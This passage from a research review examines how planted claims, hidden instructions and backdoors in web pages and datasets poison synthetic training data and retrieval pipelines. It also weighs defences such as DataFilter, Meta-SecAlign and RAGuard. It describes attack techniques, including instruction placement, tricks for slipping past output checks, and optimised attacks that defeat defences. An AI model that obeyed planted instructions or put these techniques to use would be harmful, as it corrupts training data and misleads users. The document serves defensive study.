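Paraphrasing the poisoned data cut the average rate at which students named the target from 55.7% to 35.9%, a drop of about 36%. The rate fell in 15 of the 16 comparisons, and in five of them it fell by more than half. Students trained on clean data named the target only 0.25% of the time on average, so the attack clearly survived paraphrasing in most cases. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions "marginal", but the figures don't support that. "Marginal" is a fairer description of the effect of filtering the data with a judge model that had a full description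 of the attack, which left the average at 47.7%.

Paraphrasing worked best against the preference for Stalin, which fell by 55% on average, and worst against the preference for the United Kingdom, which fell by 11%. The UK average includes the only increase, from 36% to 52% in GPT-4.1 mini. That increase is probably noise, since the same student fell from 52% to 40% on a broader measure that also accepts Ireland. The broader measure counts every answer the narrower one does, so the two results after paraphrasing, 52% on the narrower measure and 40% on the broader one, must come from separate samples.

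Training itself added more noise. OLMo 2 named Stalin 2% of the time after training on the full poisoned dataset, but 35% of the time after training on the same data with a random tenth removed. Draganov and colleagues could not afford to repeat each run, so the averages are much more reliable than any single result.

### What carries the preference

Phantom Transfer works between unrelated models, so a shared base model can't be the whole explanation. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations in pre-training between certain phrasings and particular people or places. A teacher that has a strong preference for a target would use the associated phrasings more often, and a student with the same associations would pick up the preference from them.

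This would explain why some targets work much better than others. Of the 30 public figures tested, Marie Curie gained 38 to 58 percentage points, depending on the size of the student model, while George Orwell, Angela Merkel and Pablo Picasso gained nothing at any size. If the explanation is right, the attack should fail for a brand like Halvorn, because a model whose training data never mentioned the brand has no associations to exploit.

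Some of the cues also appear to be ordinary words that the filters missed. Feng and colleagues listed words that hint at Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace" and "reverence", and found one of them in about 1 in 200 rows of the released dataset. Of the rows it checked, a different judge model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, rejected about half of those with these words and 2% of those without. When Feng and colleagues generated a new dataset and had Gemini filter it, students named Catholicism about half as often. This was a single run with one training method, but it counts against Draganov and colleagues' claim that a defender who knows exactly how the attack works still cannot filter it out.

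The training method also affects how strongly the preference transfers. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In one of Feng and colleagues' comparisons, a student trained with LoRA on the pro-Catholicism data named Catholicism 53% of the time, against 14% for a student whose weights were all trained. Draganov and colleagues used LoRA for the students they trained themselves. Pre-training changes all the weights, so these results may overstate the danger at that stage. In the experiments with number sequences, however, full training also transferred the preference strongly once there were hundreds of thousands of examples.

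### Why dilution works against this attack

The success of Phantom Transfer depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned, unlike that of the backdoors Souly and colleagues planted, which depended on the number of poisoned documents. Draganov and colleagues trained Gemma 3 on mixtures of clean answers and poisoned, pro-Catholicism ones. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked about as well as one with twice as many of each, because both were 40% poisoned.

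This test covered one student and one target. But Feng and colleagues also found that adding clean answers weakened the attack with every training method they used, in tests with the Reagan data and a student of the same size.

The difference makes sense because a preference spread across ordinary answers is not tied to a rare trigger, so every clean answer trains the student back towards its normal style. Making the same number of rewrites from every seed does not raise the poisoned share, so it cannot strengthen this kind of attack.

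The type of prompt also matters. The student named Catholicism more than half the time after training on 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, but less than 20% of the time after training on answers to narrower prompts. Open-ended prompts give the teacher more choice in what to write.

### Why the two studies disagree

Plain paraphrasing cut the success of Halloran and Bhatt's backdoors by 45% and that of Phantom Transfer by 36%. The figures come from different tests, but they hardly suggest that rewriting works in one case and fails in the other. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as protection. Halloran and Bhatt compare their results with no defence, while Draganov and colleagues ask whether the model behaves as if it had never been poisoned. Halloran and Bhatt's best method also falls short of that stricter standard, at least for the poison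 without a trigger.

Whether paraphrasing works depends partly on the kind of poison. Rewording can break a backdoor that depends on a few fixed words, but Phantom Transfer spreads its signal across thousands of answers that each contribute a little. Part of that signal seems to lie in the content of the teacher's answers rather than their wording. When asked to recommend a film, the pro-Catholic teacher answered "Silence", which is about Jesuit missionaries. A judge model caught that example, but it may have missed subtler ones, which a faithful paraphrase would keep. Short answers also leave little room for rewording. For example, GPT-5.1-mini changed "Spending exceeds revenue" to "Expenditures exceed revenues".

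Draganov and colleagues also made a backdoor version, in which a mention of Reagan makes the student favour Catholicism. The trigger was a subject instead of a fixed string, and they had filtered Reagan's name out of the training data. The backdoor still worked after paraphrasing. Rewording therefore does not always break a backdoor, and Halloran and Bhatt's results may apply only to triggers made of particular words.

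Halloran and Bhatt told their rewriter to remove harmful content, while GPT-5.1-mini only had to paraphrase. But against the backdoors, that safety prompt alone did no better than a plain paraphrase. It would probably do little against Phantom Transfer either, because a list of fruits or a definition of an API contains nothing harmful to remove. The benign samples might help more by pulling the rewriter towards ordinary answers, but nobody has tried them on this attack.

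### How much control the attacks require

Someone who plants web pages has far less power than the attacker in Draganov and colleagues' study, who chooses the teacher, gives it a hidden instruction, and supplies every answer in the training set. The smallest poisoned share in the study's mixtures was 10%. An adversary who managed to comment on every suitable page in Graf and colleagues' crawl would reach about 2% of the filtered corpus, and most of the text on those pages would still be someone else's. Phantom Transfer is a more realistic threat from a person who publishes a fine-tuning dataset, or from a company whose model other developers use to generate their own.

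Halloran and Bhatt's backdoor experiments also assume a powerful attacker, since half of the examples were poisoned. Their experiment without a trigger comes closer to what an outsider might achieve, because 100 harmful examples were enough to undo most of the models' safety training. But those examples went directly into a set of only 5,000. Neither study started from web pages or trained a model from scratch on the rewritten text.

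## Compliance tests: instructions hidden in source documents

Unlike a planted claim, a planted instruction doesn't have to survive a paraphrase, but it works only if the generator obeys it.

### Why a generator can obey its source

A WRAP-style prompt puts the developer's request and the web page in the same turn, so the generator receives them with no reliable boundary between them. Chat models mark turns with special tokens, which a web page can't forge because the software that turns text into tokens keeps them out of ordinary text. But as Penman explains in *Semantic Overlays* (2026), these tokens mark only where one turn ends and the next begins, so they don't separate the request from the page.

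The layout of such a prompt may also help the adversary. The passage comes after the request, so an instruction at the end of the passage is the last thing the model processes before it starts writing. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) always placed the planted instructions at the end in one of its tests because they worked best there. Splitting pages into short passages could also help the adversary, since a planted line takes up more of a 300-token passage than of a whole page.

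If the nursery page includes an instruction for AI systems to praise Halvorn, the generator might leave it out. It might copy the instruction as text, perhaps as "AI systems should praise Halvorn", which adds an odd sentence to the training data but no praise. Or it might follow the instruction and write a paragraph about how good the paint is.

Automatic scoring can wrongly count quoting a planted instruction as obeying it. One benchmark in Penman's study counts an attack as successful if a phishing address appears in the output. On two of its datasets, the only success it recorded against Penman's defence was a response that quoted the planted sentence while reasoning about it, then answered the question without the address.

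### Summarising pages with real hidden instructions

Khodayari and colleagues avoided this problem by checking every response by hand. They selected 100 different instructions from those they had found online and asked 13 models to summarise the pages the instructions came from. Each model received every page in four formats: plain text, HTML code, the raw server response including its headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The models obeyed the planted instruction in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%.

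| Models | Trials | Obeyed | Failed with an error | Pointed out the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 8 billion parameters) | 1,200 | 4.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium (8 to 70 billion) | 2,000 | 0.6% | 14.2% | 20.7% |
| Large (70 billion or more) | 1,200 | 1.2% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Closed (size not public) | 800 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 25.1% |

How often models obeyed depended heavily on the format. They obeyed 3.9% of the time on plain text, 1.1% on HTML and on snapshots, and 0.2% on raw responses. Plain text loses the clues in HTML that a sentence was hidden. But part of the difference arose because models sometimes produced no summary, and so could not obey the instruction. This happened on 25.8% of raw responses and 20.3% of HTML pages, mostly because the page was too long for the model's context window.

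Small models obeyed most often on plain text, at 8.0%, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. That is 24 of 300 trials, so the other 26 times small models obeyed were in formats that kept some structure, a rate of about 2.9%. The low figures for structured formats are averages over all 13 models, so they understate how often small models obeyed.

In six cases, a model warned that the page contained a malicious instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

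### What this implies for rewriting

A typical rewriting pipeline uses a small model and plain text, the two conditions that produced the 8% rate. FinePhrase's generator, SmolLM2, was not among the 13 models tested. The web-crawl estimate was that at most about 930 of FinePhrase's source pages contained known kinds of hidden instruction. If SmolLM2 obeyed 8% of the time, with four rewrites per page, it would have followed these instructions in at most about 300 of 1.35 billion outputs, and many of those would contain random numbers or similar nonsense. Instructions already on the web are therefore probably a negligible source of poison in such a dataset at present.

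A deliberate campaign could succeed more often, because the 8% rate describes crude instructions, most of them not written for a rewriting model. Penman's results for a single undefended model, Qwen3.5-9B, vary widely with the attack. When the model summarised 14,441 documents with planted instructions, it followed them 6.3% of the time. When the material for an unrelated task contained a harmless extra question, it answered that question 71.7% of the time. On a set of realistic attacks hidden in passages for question answering, it followed the instructions 97.5% of the time.

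An obedience rate of 8% makes instructions look like a poor choice for an adversary, since 65.3% of biased comparisons survived GPT-4o-mini's paraphrase. At obedience rates like the last two above, instructions would reach more training documents than claims do, and the adversary could choose what those documents contain.

The model may also copy an instruction without obeying it. This is probably more common in rewriting than in summarising, because a faithful rewrite is supposed to keep everything, whereas a summary leaves out most of a page and usually drops a stray line.

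### Tests closer to a generator's work

An appendix to *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of rewriting. In the test, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model than most rewriting pipelines use, was told to rewrite 804 ordinary instructions more clearly and concisely. None of the instructions was an attack. A judge model rated only 19.8% of the outputs as correct paraphrases. If the instruction had been "List three causes of damp", for instance, a typical failure would be to list three causes instead of rewriting the sentence.

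This was a hard case because the sentence was the whole source, with no surrounding text to show that it came from a document. Some failures may also have been bad paraphrases rather than obedience. Still, a forum post that is only a question, or a passage cut from a set of exercises, looks much like these sentences. A generator that answers such a post instead of rephrasing it puts its own opinion into the training data, even when there is no adversary.

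Chen and colleagues also tested a task that resembles expansion. They had a model insert 2 to 10 versions of the same instruction into the middle of each of about 11,000 news articles, wording them to fit the surrounding text. They then asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to write three follow-up questions a journalist might ask. In 52.9% of cases, the model's response began with the word specified in the planted instructions. Repetition and careful wording therefore seem to help an attack considerably, although this test did not measure their separate effects.

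Translation is another kind of rewriting that developers use to make training data. InfoQ (2026) describes a dataset that Hugging Face made by having Google's Gemma 3 27B translate non-English web pages into English. Hugging Face found that the translated text trains English models about as well as ordinary English web text.

*A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024) tested translation systems on questions, some of which had an added line asking for an answer instead of a translation. A judge model classified each output as a translation, an answer or something else.

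| Systems | Translated (no attack) | Answered (no attack) | Translated (attack) | Answered (attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models | 92% | 6% | 48% | 46% |
| Language models fine-tuned to translate | 93% | 6% | 65% | 26% |
| Commercial online translators | 91% | 7% | 76% | 14% |

The general-purpose models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now old, but the difference between the first two rows is still interesting because models trained for one task were more likely to stick to it. A dedicated rewriter might have the same advantage. SmolLM2 may already have some of it, since Niklaus and colleagues mention that its training included explicit rewriting tasks.

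A larger generator is not necessarily safer. In the Meta-SecAlign study, the most capable of three undefended Llama models was the most vulnerable on every benchmark in the comparison, but in Khodayari and colleagues' trials, small models did worst. Small models may fail because they lose track of the task, and capable ones because they are better at carrying out whatever instruction they find.

*Rapid Poison* (2026) describes an attack on an actual synthetic-data pipeline. The attack used planted instructions designed to make the generator output samples the attacker chose.

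Besides obeying instructions in a page, a generator can refuse to process the page because of its content. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 3% of requests to translate social-media text, often because of offensive content, and up to 8% when guidelines told it to preserve profanity. An adversary might exploit this by adding offensive text to pages they want to keep out of a synthetic dataset. If the developer doesn't filter out refusals, the dataset will also contain examples of a model refusing tasks.

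Models that grade or label source pages could also be targets, but researchers seem to have tested them much less. A small classifier that outputs only a score can't follow an instruction, though the instruction may change its score. The risk is greater when a chat model does the grading, since some of the instructions already online are to give a job candidate a perfect rating. If a grader followed a similar line on the nursery page, the page could reach the generator with a better score than it deserved.

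### Filtering the source text

Developers can try to remove planted instructions before the generator processes a page. Wang and colleagues built DataFilter by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to copy a text without any injected instructions. The filter receives the trusted request as well as the text, so it can keep instructions that belong there, such as the items on a to-do list.

Its training data came from about 19,000 examples in a public instruction dataset. Each example appeared once unchanged and three more times, each time with a different kind of simulated attack. The attack was at the start of the text in 20% of cases, at the end in 20%, and in the middle in the other 60%.

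An early version sometimes deleted the attack and then made up a continuation instead of copying the remaining text, much as Mistral-7B continued the unfinished turkey burger recipe. Wang and colleagues corrected this by training on texts that break off, paired with correct outputs that end at the same point.

DataFilter reduced the average success rate of attacks from over 40% to about 2% across three benchmarks, and lowered the protected model's usefulness by about one percentage point. Methods that need less compute were less effective. On one benchmark of AI agents, the two strongest attacks succeeded about 42% of the time against an undefended GPT-4o. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text reduced this to about 20%. PromptGuard, a detector with only 86 million parameters, reduced it to 26% for one attack and 36% for the other.

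DataFilter would be hard to use on every page in a rewriting pipeline. It has almost five times as many parameters as SmolLM2 and must write out each page in full, so filtering could take more compute than rewriting. A general request to rephrase a page also gives the filter little information about which sentences belong. Recipes, tutorials and manuals consist largely of commands, and a filter that deleted those commands would ruin some of the most useful pages.

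*CommandSans* (2025) draws a more suitable distinction by labelling only instructions aimed at AI systems, not those meant for people. GPT-4 produced the training labels, and manual checks of 100 samples per run found that fewer than 5% on average were wrong. A filter like this would leave a recipe unchanged. But the 804 sentences that confused Llama weren't addressed to an AI system either, so the generator would still need to handle ordinary commands correctly.

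### Training the generator to treat pages as data

Meta-SecAlign trains the model to ignore instructions in untrusted text, which the developer puts in a separately labeled part of the prompt. This suits a synthetic-data pipeline because its operator always knows which text came from the web.

Each training example, x, contains a request and some material with an unrelated instruction planted in it. The original model supplies two answers, a good one to the request with clean material and a bad one to the planted instruction. Training then minimises

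loss = −log σ(β · log[π(good | x) / π₀(good | x)] − β · log[π(bad | x) / π₀(bad | x)])

Here π is the probability the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability the original model gives to it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls when the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one than it was in the original model.

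When the planted instructions always came at the end, the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including real requests from users, and it completed only 15.5% of tasks on the agent benchmark. Putting about half of the planted instructions at the beginning raised the completion rate to 84.5%.

With this training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly paraphrased 78.9% of the 804 sentences, up from 19.8%. The attack on news articles never succeeded. On a benchmark of 9,160 planted instructions, where an attack counted as successful if any of six versions worked, the success rate fell from 99.7% to 4.0%. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the same rate fell from 97.3% to 5.8%.

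The trained model takes no more compute to run than the original. Training an 8-billion-parameter version took less than half an hour on eight graphics processors, a trivial amount of compute compared with generating hundreds of billions of tokens. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the training affects the quality of synthetic data. Even after training, more than a fifth of the paraphrases were wrong.

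Penman's method adds small networks, called overlays, without changing the model's weights. The overlays alter the model's internal representation of untrusted text to mark it as something not to obey. A web page can't add or remove this mark because it isn't part of the text. With an overlay, Qwen3.5-9B obeyed 0.1% of the instructions in the 14,441 summarised documents, down from 6.3%. It could still quote all 500 test passages exactly, which matters for a rewriter that has to preserve facts.

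### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Most of these results come from attacks that were not written to defeat the defence being tested. Attackers who adapt to the defence do better, especially if they have a copy of the model. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, reached success rates of up to 70% against SecAlign, the predecessor of Meta-SecAlign, and a similar defence. Against Meta-SecAlign, an attack optimised with access to the weights succeeded 47.1% of the time on the 70-billion-parameter model. The same kind of attack succeeded against Penman's overlay on 72% of 50 items, and on 14% after further training against that attack. Wang and colleagues did not test optimised attacks on DataFilter, and acknowledge that the most advanced ones can break all existing defences.

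An adversary could prepare such an attack using a downloadable generator, but would still have to guess which generator a developer will use next. The planted text would also have to still work after extraction and filtering. An attack optimised for one exact prompt might fail if the developer changes the wording or cuts the page in a different place.

### Checking the output against the source

A check after generation can catch an obeyed instruction even if every earlier defence has failed. Miceli-Barone and Sun used simple checks of whether a translated question still ended in a question mark, was in the right language, and was closer in wording to a reference translation than to a list of likely answers.

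A developer can compare rewritten text with its source page, although there is no reference rewrite to check it against. Some pipelines already have a suitable place for this comparison. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one that combines generators with filters and verifiers and tries to balance faithfulness to the source against variety.

Comparing the output with its source page should easily reveal when the generator has turned a page about paint into a list of random numbers or an essay on vaccines. The check has to be looser when the generator is supposed to turn the page into a maths problem, because a correct output may then share few words with its source. If the developer uses a language model to make the comparison, that model also needs protection from the planted instruction, which is still in the source page.

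A careful adversary would ask for something small, such as one sentence recommending Halvorn at the end of an otherwise faithful rewrite. A judge that looks for unsupported claims might flag the addition. But if the adversary also posts the recommendation as an ordinary comment on the same page, the source supports the added sentence, and it passes the check.

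## Poisoned retrieval sources: evidence from question-answering systems

Some pipelines search for source documents instead of rewriting every page in a collection. The developer starts with a list of questions and a large body of text cut into passages. For each question, the pipeline uses an embedding model to find the passages closest in meaning, often five or ten. The generator writes an answer from these passages, and the pipeline stores the question and answer as a training pair.

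A planted passage affects the training pair only if the search step returns it and the generator relies on it. Researchers have measured both steps in question-answering systems, which work the same way except that their answers go to users instead of a training set.

### One planted passage per question

Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, made up a false answer to each of several thousand test questions and planted one passage containing each answer. The attack takes the passage that already ranks first for a question and changes some of its words so that it will still rank high after a sentence is added. A language model then adds a sentence that states the false answer in the same style as the passage.

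On Natural Questions, with a collection of 361,000 passages, the planted passage reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions, and the system endorsed the false answer for 57.5%. On MS MARCO, with 8.8 million passages, the figures were 81.3% and 54.8%. In a test on 1,500 sampled questions with 21 million passages, of which only 0.016% were planted, the planted passage reached the top ten 74.2% of the time, and 41.5% of answers were false. Qian attributes the drop from the rates with 361,000 passages to more competition from other passages. A larger collection gives some protection, but not enough on its own.

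The planted claim may not account for all of the 57.5%. When Qian planted the reworded passages without the false sentence, the judge model still counted 21.3% of answers as endorsing the false answer. Qian calls these cases incidental but does not explain them.

The rewording also requires more skill than posting a comment. When Qian added a false sentence without rewording the original passage, the passage reached the top ten only 38.2% of the time, and 14.7% of answers were false. The full attack used the internal workings of the embedding model. When Qian tried the same passages on five other retrieval systems, they reached the top ten 64.7% of the time on average and produced false answers 39.3% of the time.

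### Attacks without knowledge of the questions

Developers seldom publish their questions in advance, so an adversary would have trouble writing a passage for each one. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the adversary knows neither the questions nor the models and can plant only one document. The attack falsifies a real document and has a language model invent questions that six kinds of reader, from novice to expert, might ask about it. It works those questions into the text, then revises the text using feedback from stand-in models.

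The experiments included 1,000 trials on each of three collections, with GPT-4o mini writing the answers. In one version of the attack, the adversary falsified a single fact. In the other, one document had to mislead readers about many facts. The published rates of false answers cover only trials in which the search step returned the planted document. The last column of the table multiplies these rates by the retrieval rate to give the share of all trials in which the attack succeeded.

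| Collection | What the adversary falsified | Planted document in top five | False answers when in top five | False answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | One fact | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| Financial reports | One fact | 99.7% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| News events | One fact | 100.0% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Biomedical papers | Many facts | 40.2% | 46.8% | 18.8% |
| Financial reports | Many facts | 40.5% | 42.7% | 17.3% |
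| News events | Many facts | 89.7% | 17.5% | 15.7% |

The adversary did not know the wording of the test question, but the question was always about the document they had falsified. In a real pipeline, many planted documents would match no question.

Giving the generator 20 biomedical passages instead of five left the overall rate of false answers almost unchanged, at 59.7%. Among trials that returned the planted document, the share of false answers fell from 78.3% to 62.8%, but the search step returned that document more often, in 95.1% of trials.

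Paraphrasing the documents did not help much either. It reduced the 78.3% to 74.4%, which is consistent with Graf and colleagues' finding that claims often survive a paraphrase. A detector based on GPT-4o mini caught only 2.6% of the planted documents.

Both Qian and Chen, He and colleagues put their text directly into the collection. An outsider's text would first have to get through crawling and filtering, as only about 4% of comments did in Graf and colleagues' simulation.

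### Newer models and invented brands

Qian tested only older generators, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models on invented brands in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. Their study is the closest to the Halvorn example. They cite a televised investigation from March 2026 that made up a fitness tracker and published fake reviews of it, after which several chatbots recommended it.

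The models answered 120 shopping questions by searching a collection of 72,039 real web pages and 770 planted ones. Some planted pages simply asserted that a fake brand was good. Others put the claim in a buying guide or ranking, and others supported it with fake ratings, certificates and customer feedback. Bi and colleagues counted how often a model recommended the fake brand after a planted page about it appeared in the model's search results or in a page the model opened.

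Across the ten models, the rate ranged from 26.6% to 59.7% with bare assertions and from 31.7% to 69.4% with fake supporting evidence. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 29.7% with bare assertions to 51.6% with fake evidence, although a few models did slightly better against the fake evidence. A prompt warning about planted content lowered Claude's rates to 17.2% and 33.3%, but it made no difference to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on bare assertions.

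Reasoning before answering also made the models less likely to recommend fake brands. With the standard prompt, Kimi K3 recommended them 38.1% of the time with reasoning and 47.8% without it. For Qwen3.8-27B, the rates were 34.2% and 50.3%. A developer who turns reasoning off to save money on millions of answers may therefore let more planted claims into the training data.

The order of search results matters too. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) reports that the accuracy of six leading models collapsed when a single plausible false article appeared at the top of the results, even though the models could also reach truthful sources. They did little extra searching to check the article's claim.

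### Defences in the search step

Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, try to keep planted documents from reaching the generator. RAGPart splits each document into N fragments and embeds each one. It averages the embeddings for every possible combination of k fragments, runs a separate search with each set of averages, and keeps the documents that the searches return most often. Averaging weakens the effect of text designed to get a document retrieved if the adversary has put that text in only a few fragments.

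Suppose a document has five fragments, two of them poisoned, and RAGPart averages three at a time. There are ten combinations, and nine contain at least one poisoned fragment. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that averaging makes a single poisoned fragment harmless, so only combinations with two or more count as poisoned:

10 − 1 − (2 · 3) = 3

Here 1 is the number of combinations with no poisoned fragment, and 2 · 3 is the number with exactly one. That leaves three of the ten combinations, which is less than half, so the planted document loses the vote. The guarantee depends on the assumption about averaging, which is plausible but not certain to hold for every document.

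RAGMask hides short stretches of each highly ranked document in turn. If hiding a stretch makes the document much less similar to the question, RAGMask removes that stretch and ranks the document again. Both methods reduced the success of four kinds of attack, including one that pasted the question itself into an irrelevant document.

Neither method can stop a fluent false statement that is relevant to the question. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document stating that Berlin is the capital of France. An embedding model should rate that document as highly relevant to a question about France's capital, because the model measures what a text is about, not whether it is true. The Halvorn claim is similarly relevant whenever someone asks which paint to use in a closed room.

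### Defences that compare answers

Qian tested defences during and after the search step. In the table, "re-ranking" means a second model scores each passage together with the question. A "vote" means the generator answers from each passage separately and the system picks the most common answer.

| Defence | False answers | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | None |
| Re-ranking | 46.8% | 0.12 seconds |
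| Keyword search and re-ranking | 41.5% | 0.12 seconds |
| Vote over 5 passages | 38.2% | 5 times as long in total |
| Vote over 10 passages | 31.4% | 10 times as long in total |
| All of these, with 5 passages | 25.6% | 6 times as long in total |
| All of these, with 10 passages | 21.3% | 11 times as long in total |

Voting among five passages, one of them planted, still left 38.2% of answers false. The other four would have outvoted the planted passage if they had given the right answer, but presumably many of them did not contain it and produced different replies. Pathmanathan and colleagues criticise voting because it works only when most of the passages can answer the question on their own.

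In *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026), the generator answers once with all five passages, then five more times with a different passage left out each time. The system drops the passage whose removal changes the answer most or most reduces the generator's uncertainty. In one test, training the search model to rank false passages lower reduced the attack success rate from 10.1% to 7.2%, while dropping passages this way reduced it to zero. Only 33 to 190 questions per test were open to attack, so the zero result does not rule out occasional failures.

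The method has two weaknesses that matter for training data. It may discard a good passage if that passage is the only one with the answer. It also fails when two planted passages make the same claim, because removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. Kumar and colleagues propose removing passages one after another when planted passages agree, but have not measured how well that works.

### From false answers to a trained model

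No published study appears to have trained a model on answers that a generator wrote from a poisoned collection. The nearest work concerns search agents, models that learn through trial and reward to search for information and answer questions. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) found that the document collection affected an agent's final performance more than the learning algorithm or the training settings did. When the collection lacked an important document, an agent could earn a reward by guessing from memory. Nobody had tampered with the collection, but the finding shows that defects in a collection can affect a trained model.

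*EchoSpec* (2026) describes a defence for collections where many pages repeat a false claim. It trains search agents to look for primary evidence and to decline to answer when unsure. The training uses altered sources to make the agent resistant to them.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) provides separate evidence that false answers can teach a model false facts. The researchers fine-tuned models on invented conversations that reinforced a false fact. This worked about as well as training on synthetic documents when the model learned from both the user's and the assistant's messages, but less well when it learned only from the assistant's, which is the usual practice. The conversations were also designed to teach the fact, whereas an answer based on a planted page might mention Halvorn only in passing.

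The missing experiment would not be hard to design. *DistillGuard* (2026) describes replacing 5%, 15% or 30% of a teacher model's answers with plausible wrong ones before a student model trains on them. Researchers could instead replace them with answers written from planted pages, then compare that student with one trained on answers from a clean collection.

#### What changes when the answer becomes training data

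A chatbot that recommends Halvorn because of a page it found will stop once its operator removes the page, but a model trained on the recommendation may keep repeating it. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model still named Marseille as the capital of France late in training. However, it was still training on poisoned data, so this does not show how long the error would last under clean training. As with rewrites, developers who record each answer's sources could delete the affected pairs before the next training run.

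The number of questions also matters more in a retrieval pipeline than in a rewriting pipeline, because one planted page can influence the answer to every question for which it ranks well. In a rewriting pipeline with four rewrites per page and a survival rate of 65.3%, one planted page leads to about 2.6 poisoned documents. However, the adversary cannot choose the questions in a retrieval pipeline. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* describes the same limit for poisoned generators.

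Developers can also discard an answer, which chatbot operators mostly cannot do. They can have the generator answer from each passage separately and keep the question-answer pair only if most of the answers agree. This takes more computing time, but no user is waiting. This check would also remove good answers on subjects where reliable sources disagree or only one source has the information. Halloran and Bhatt's defence of retrieving benign samples has a related difficulty, since it needs a clean reference collection.

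#### An illustration with numbers

Suppose a developer generates a million training pairs, 400 of them with questions about painting indoors, and an adversary has planted one page meant to influence many of those questions. At the rates from Chen, He and colleagues' biomedical test with many facts, the page would reach the top five retrieved results for 40.2% of the 400 questions and produce a false answer in 46.8% of those cases.

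The developer then discards answers on which the sources disagree. Suppose this removes 80% of the false answers and 20% of the others, but only 20% of the false answers if the adversary has planted several pages that agree with one another. These rates are invented.

| Step | One planted page | Several that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about painting indoors | 400 | 400 |
| Planted text in the top five | 161 | 161 |
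| False answers before filtering | 75 | 75 |
| False answers after filtering | 15 | 60 |
| Other answers after filtering | 260 | 260 |
| False share of remaining answers on the subject | 5.5% | 18.8% |

Before filtering, the 75 false answers are less than 0.01% of the million pairs but 18.8% of the pairs about painting indoors. If a claim's effect depends on how much other text on the subject contradicts it, the second figure matters more. When several planted pages agree, the filter leaves the 18.8% share unchanged because it removes false and other answers at the same rate. The second column also likely understates the number of false answers, since several planted pages would probably rank well for more questions than one page does.

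Seventy-five answers may not be enough to change a model. At 200 tokens each, they would contain 15,000 tokens, far fewer than the roughly 260,000 poisoned tokens that accompanied a ten-point shift in Graf and colleagues' models. But those models learned the claim in pre-training, and fine-tuning can change a model with much less data. In Halloran and Bhatt's experiment, 100 harmful examples undid most of a model's safety training. Those examples made up 2% of a small dataset, however, while the 75 answers would be spread through a million pairs.

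## Propagation tests: when the generator was trained on planted text

A generator can also carry poison from its own training data. If a developer generates synthetic data with a model whose training corpus included the Halvorn comment, the model might praise Halvorn even when its seeds are clean.

In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on sets of 4,000 or 5,000 examples, 2% of them poisoned. They then gave the model clean questions from other parts of the same datasets and measured the infection rate, which is the share of its answers that contained the planted content.

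### Ordinary poison rarely reaches the output

Three of the attacks had no trigger. One planted a negative opinion of Donald Trump, one a false value for the mathematical constant e, and one the claim that OpenAI is the best technology company. Liang and colleagues planted each in two ways, as standalone text and as answers to questions. They also tested five known backdoors, each with three behaviours: complying with harmful requests, replying negatively, and refusing to help.

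In 16 of these 21 tests, the attack succeeded on the upstream model more than 84% of the time. Yet the infection rate never exceeded 1.10%, so the poison's share always fell from the original 2%. According to the paper's text, infection rates were below 0.1%, but nine of the 21 rates in its tables are higher.

The explanation that Liang and colleagues offer is that ordinary questions seldom touch the poisoned subject. They searched about 4.3 million questions in three public datasets. In Tulu 3, a general-purpose instruction dataset, two of the poisoned topics came up in 0.09% and 0.24% of questions. The share was 0.23% in a dataset used for safety training and 0.00% in a large maths dataset. If planted content appears only in answers to relevant questions, then

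infection rate = share of questions that are relevant × attack success rate

Only 0.24% of questions are relevant, so even an attack that always works has an infection rate of 0.24%. A backdoor should spread even less, because clean questions rarely contain its trigger.

The highest infection rate, 1.10%, doesn't fit this explanation well. It came from the false value of e, which Liang and colleagues tested on a set of maths questions, almost none of which they had found to be relevant. The model must therefore have written the false value in answers to other questions, which is plausible because a worked solution can use e even if the question doesn't mention it.

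Liang and colleagues conclude that an adversary can't make ordinary poison spread further by planting more of it, because the adversary doesn't control the questions. They describe training on synthetic data as strongly resilient to existing attacks. But even a low infection rate can produce many poisoned documents. At a rate of 0.2%, a generator that answers a million questions would write 2,000 infected answers, despite having learned the poison from about 100 examples. If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, as it did in Souly and colleagues' experiments, ordinary poisoning may be more harmful than these infection rates suggest.

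### Planted text inside ordinary answers

Liang and colleagues then designed an attack that doesn't depend on relevant questions. They put the planted text inside normal answers to unrelated questions, for example by adding a remark about Donald Trump to a travel itinerary. The model learns that such remarks can appear in any answer, so it adds them when it responds to clean questions.

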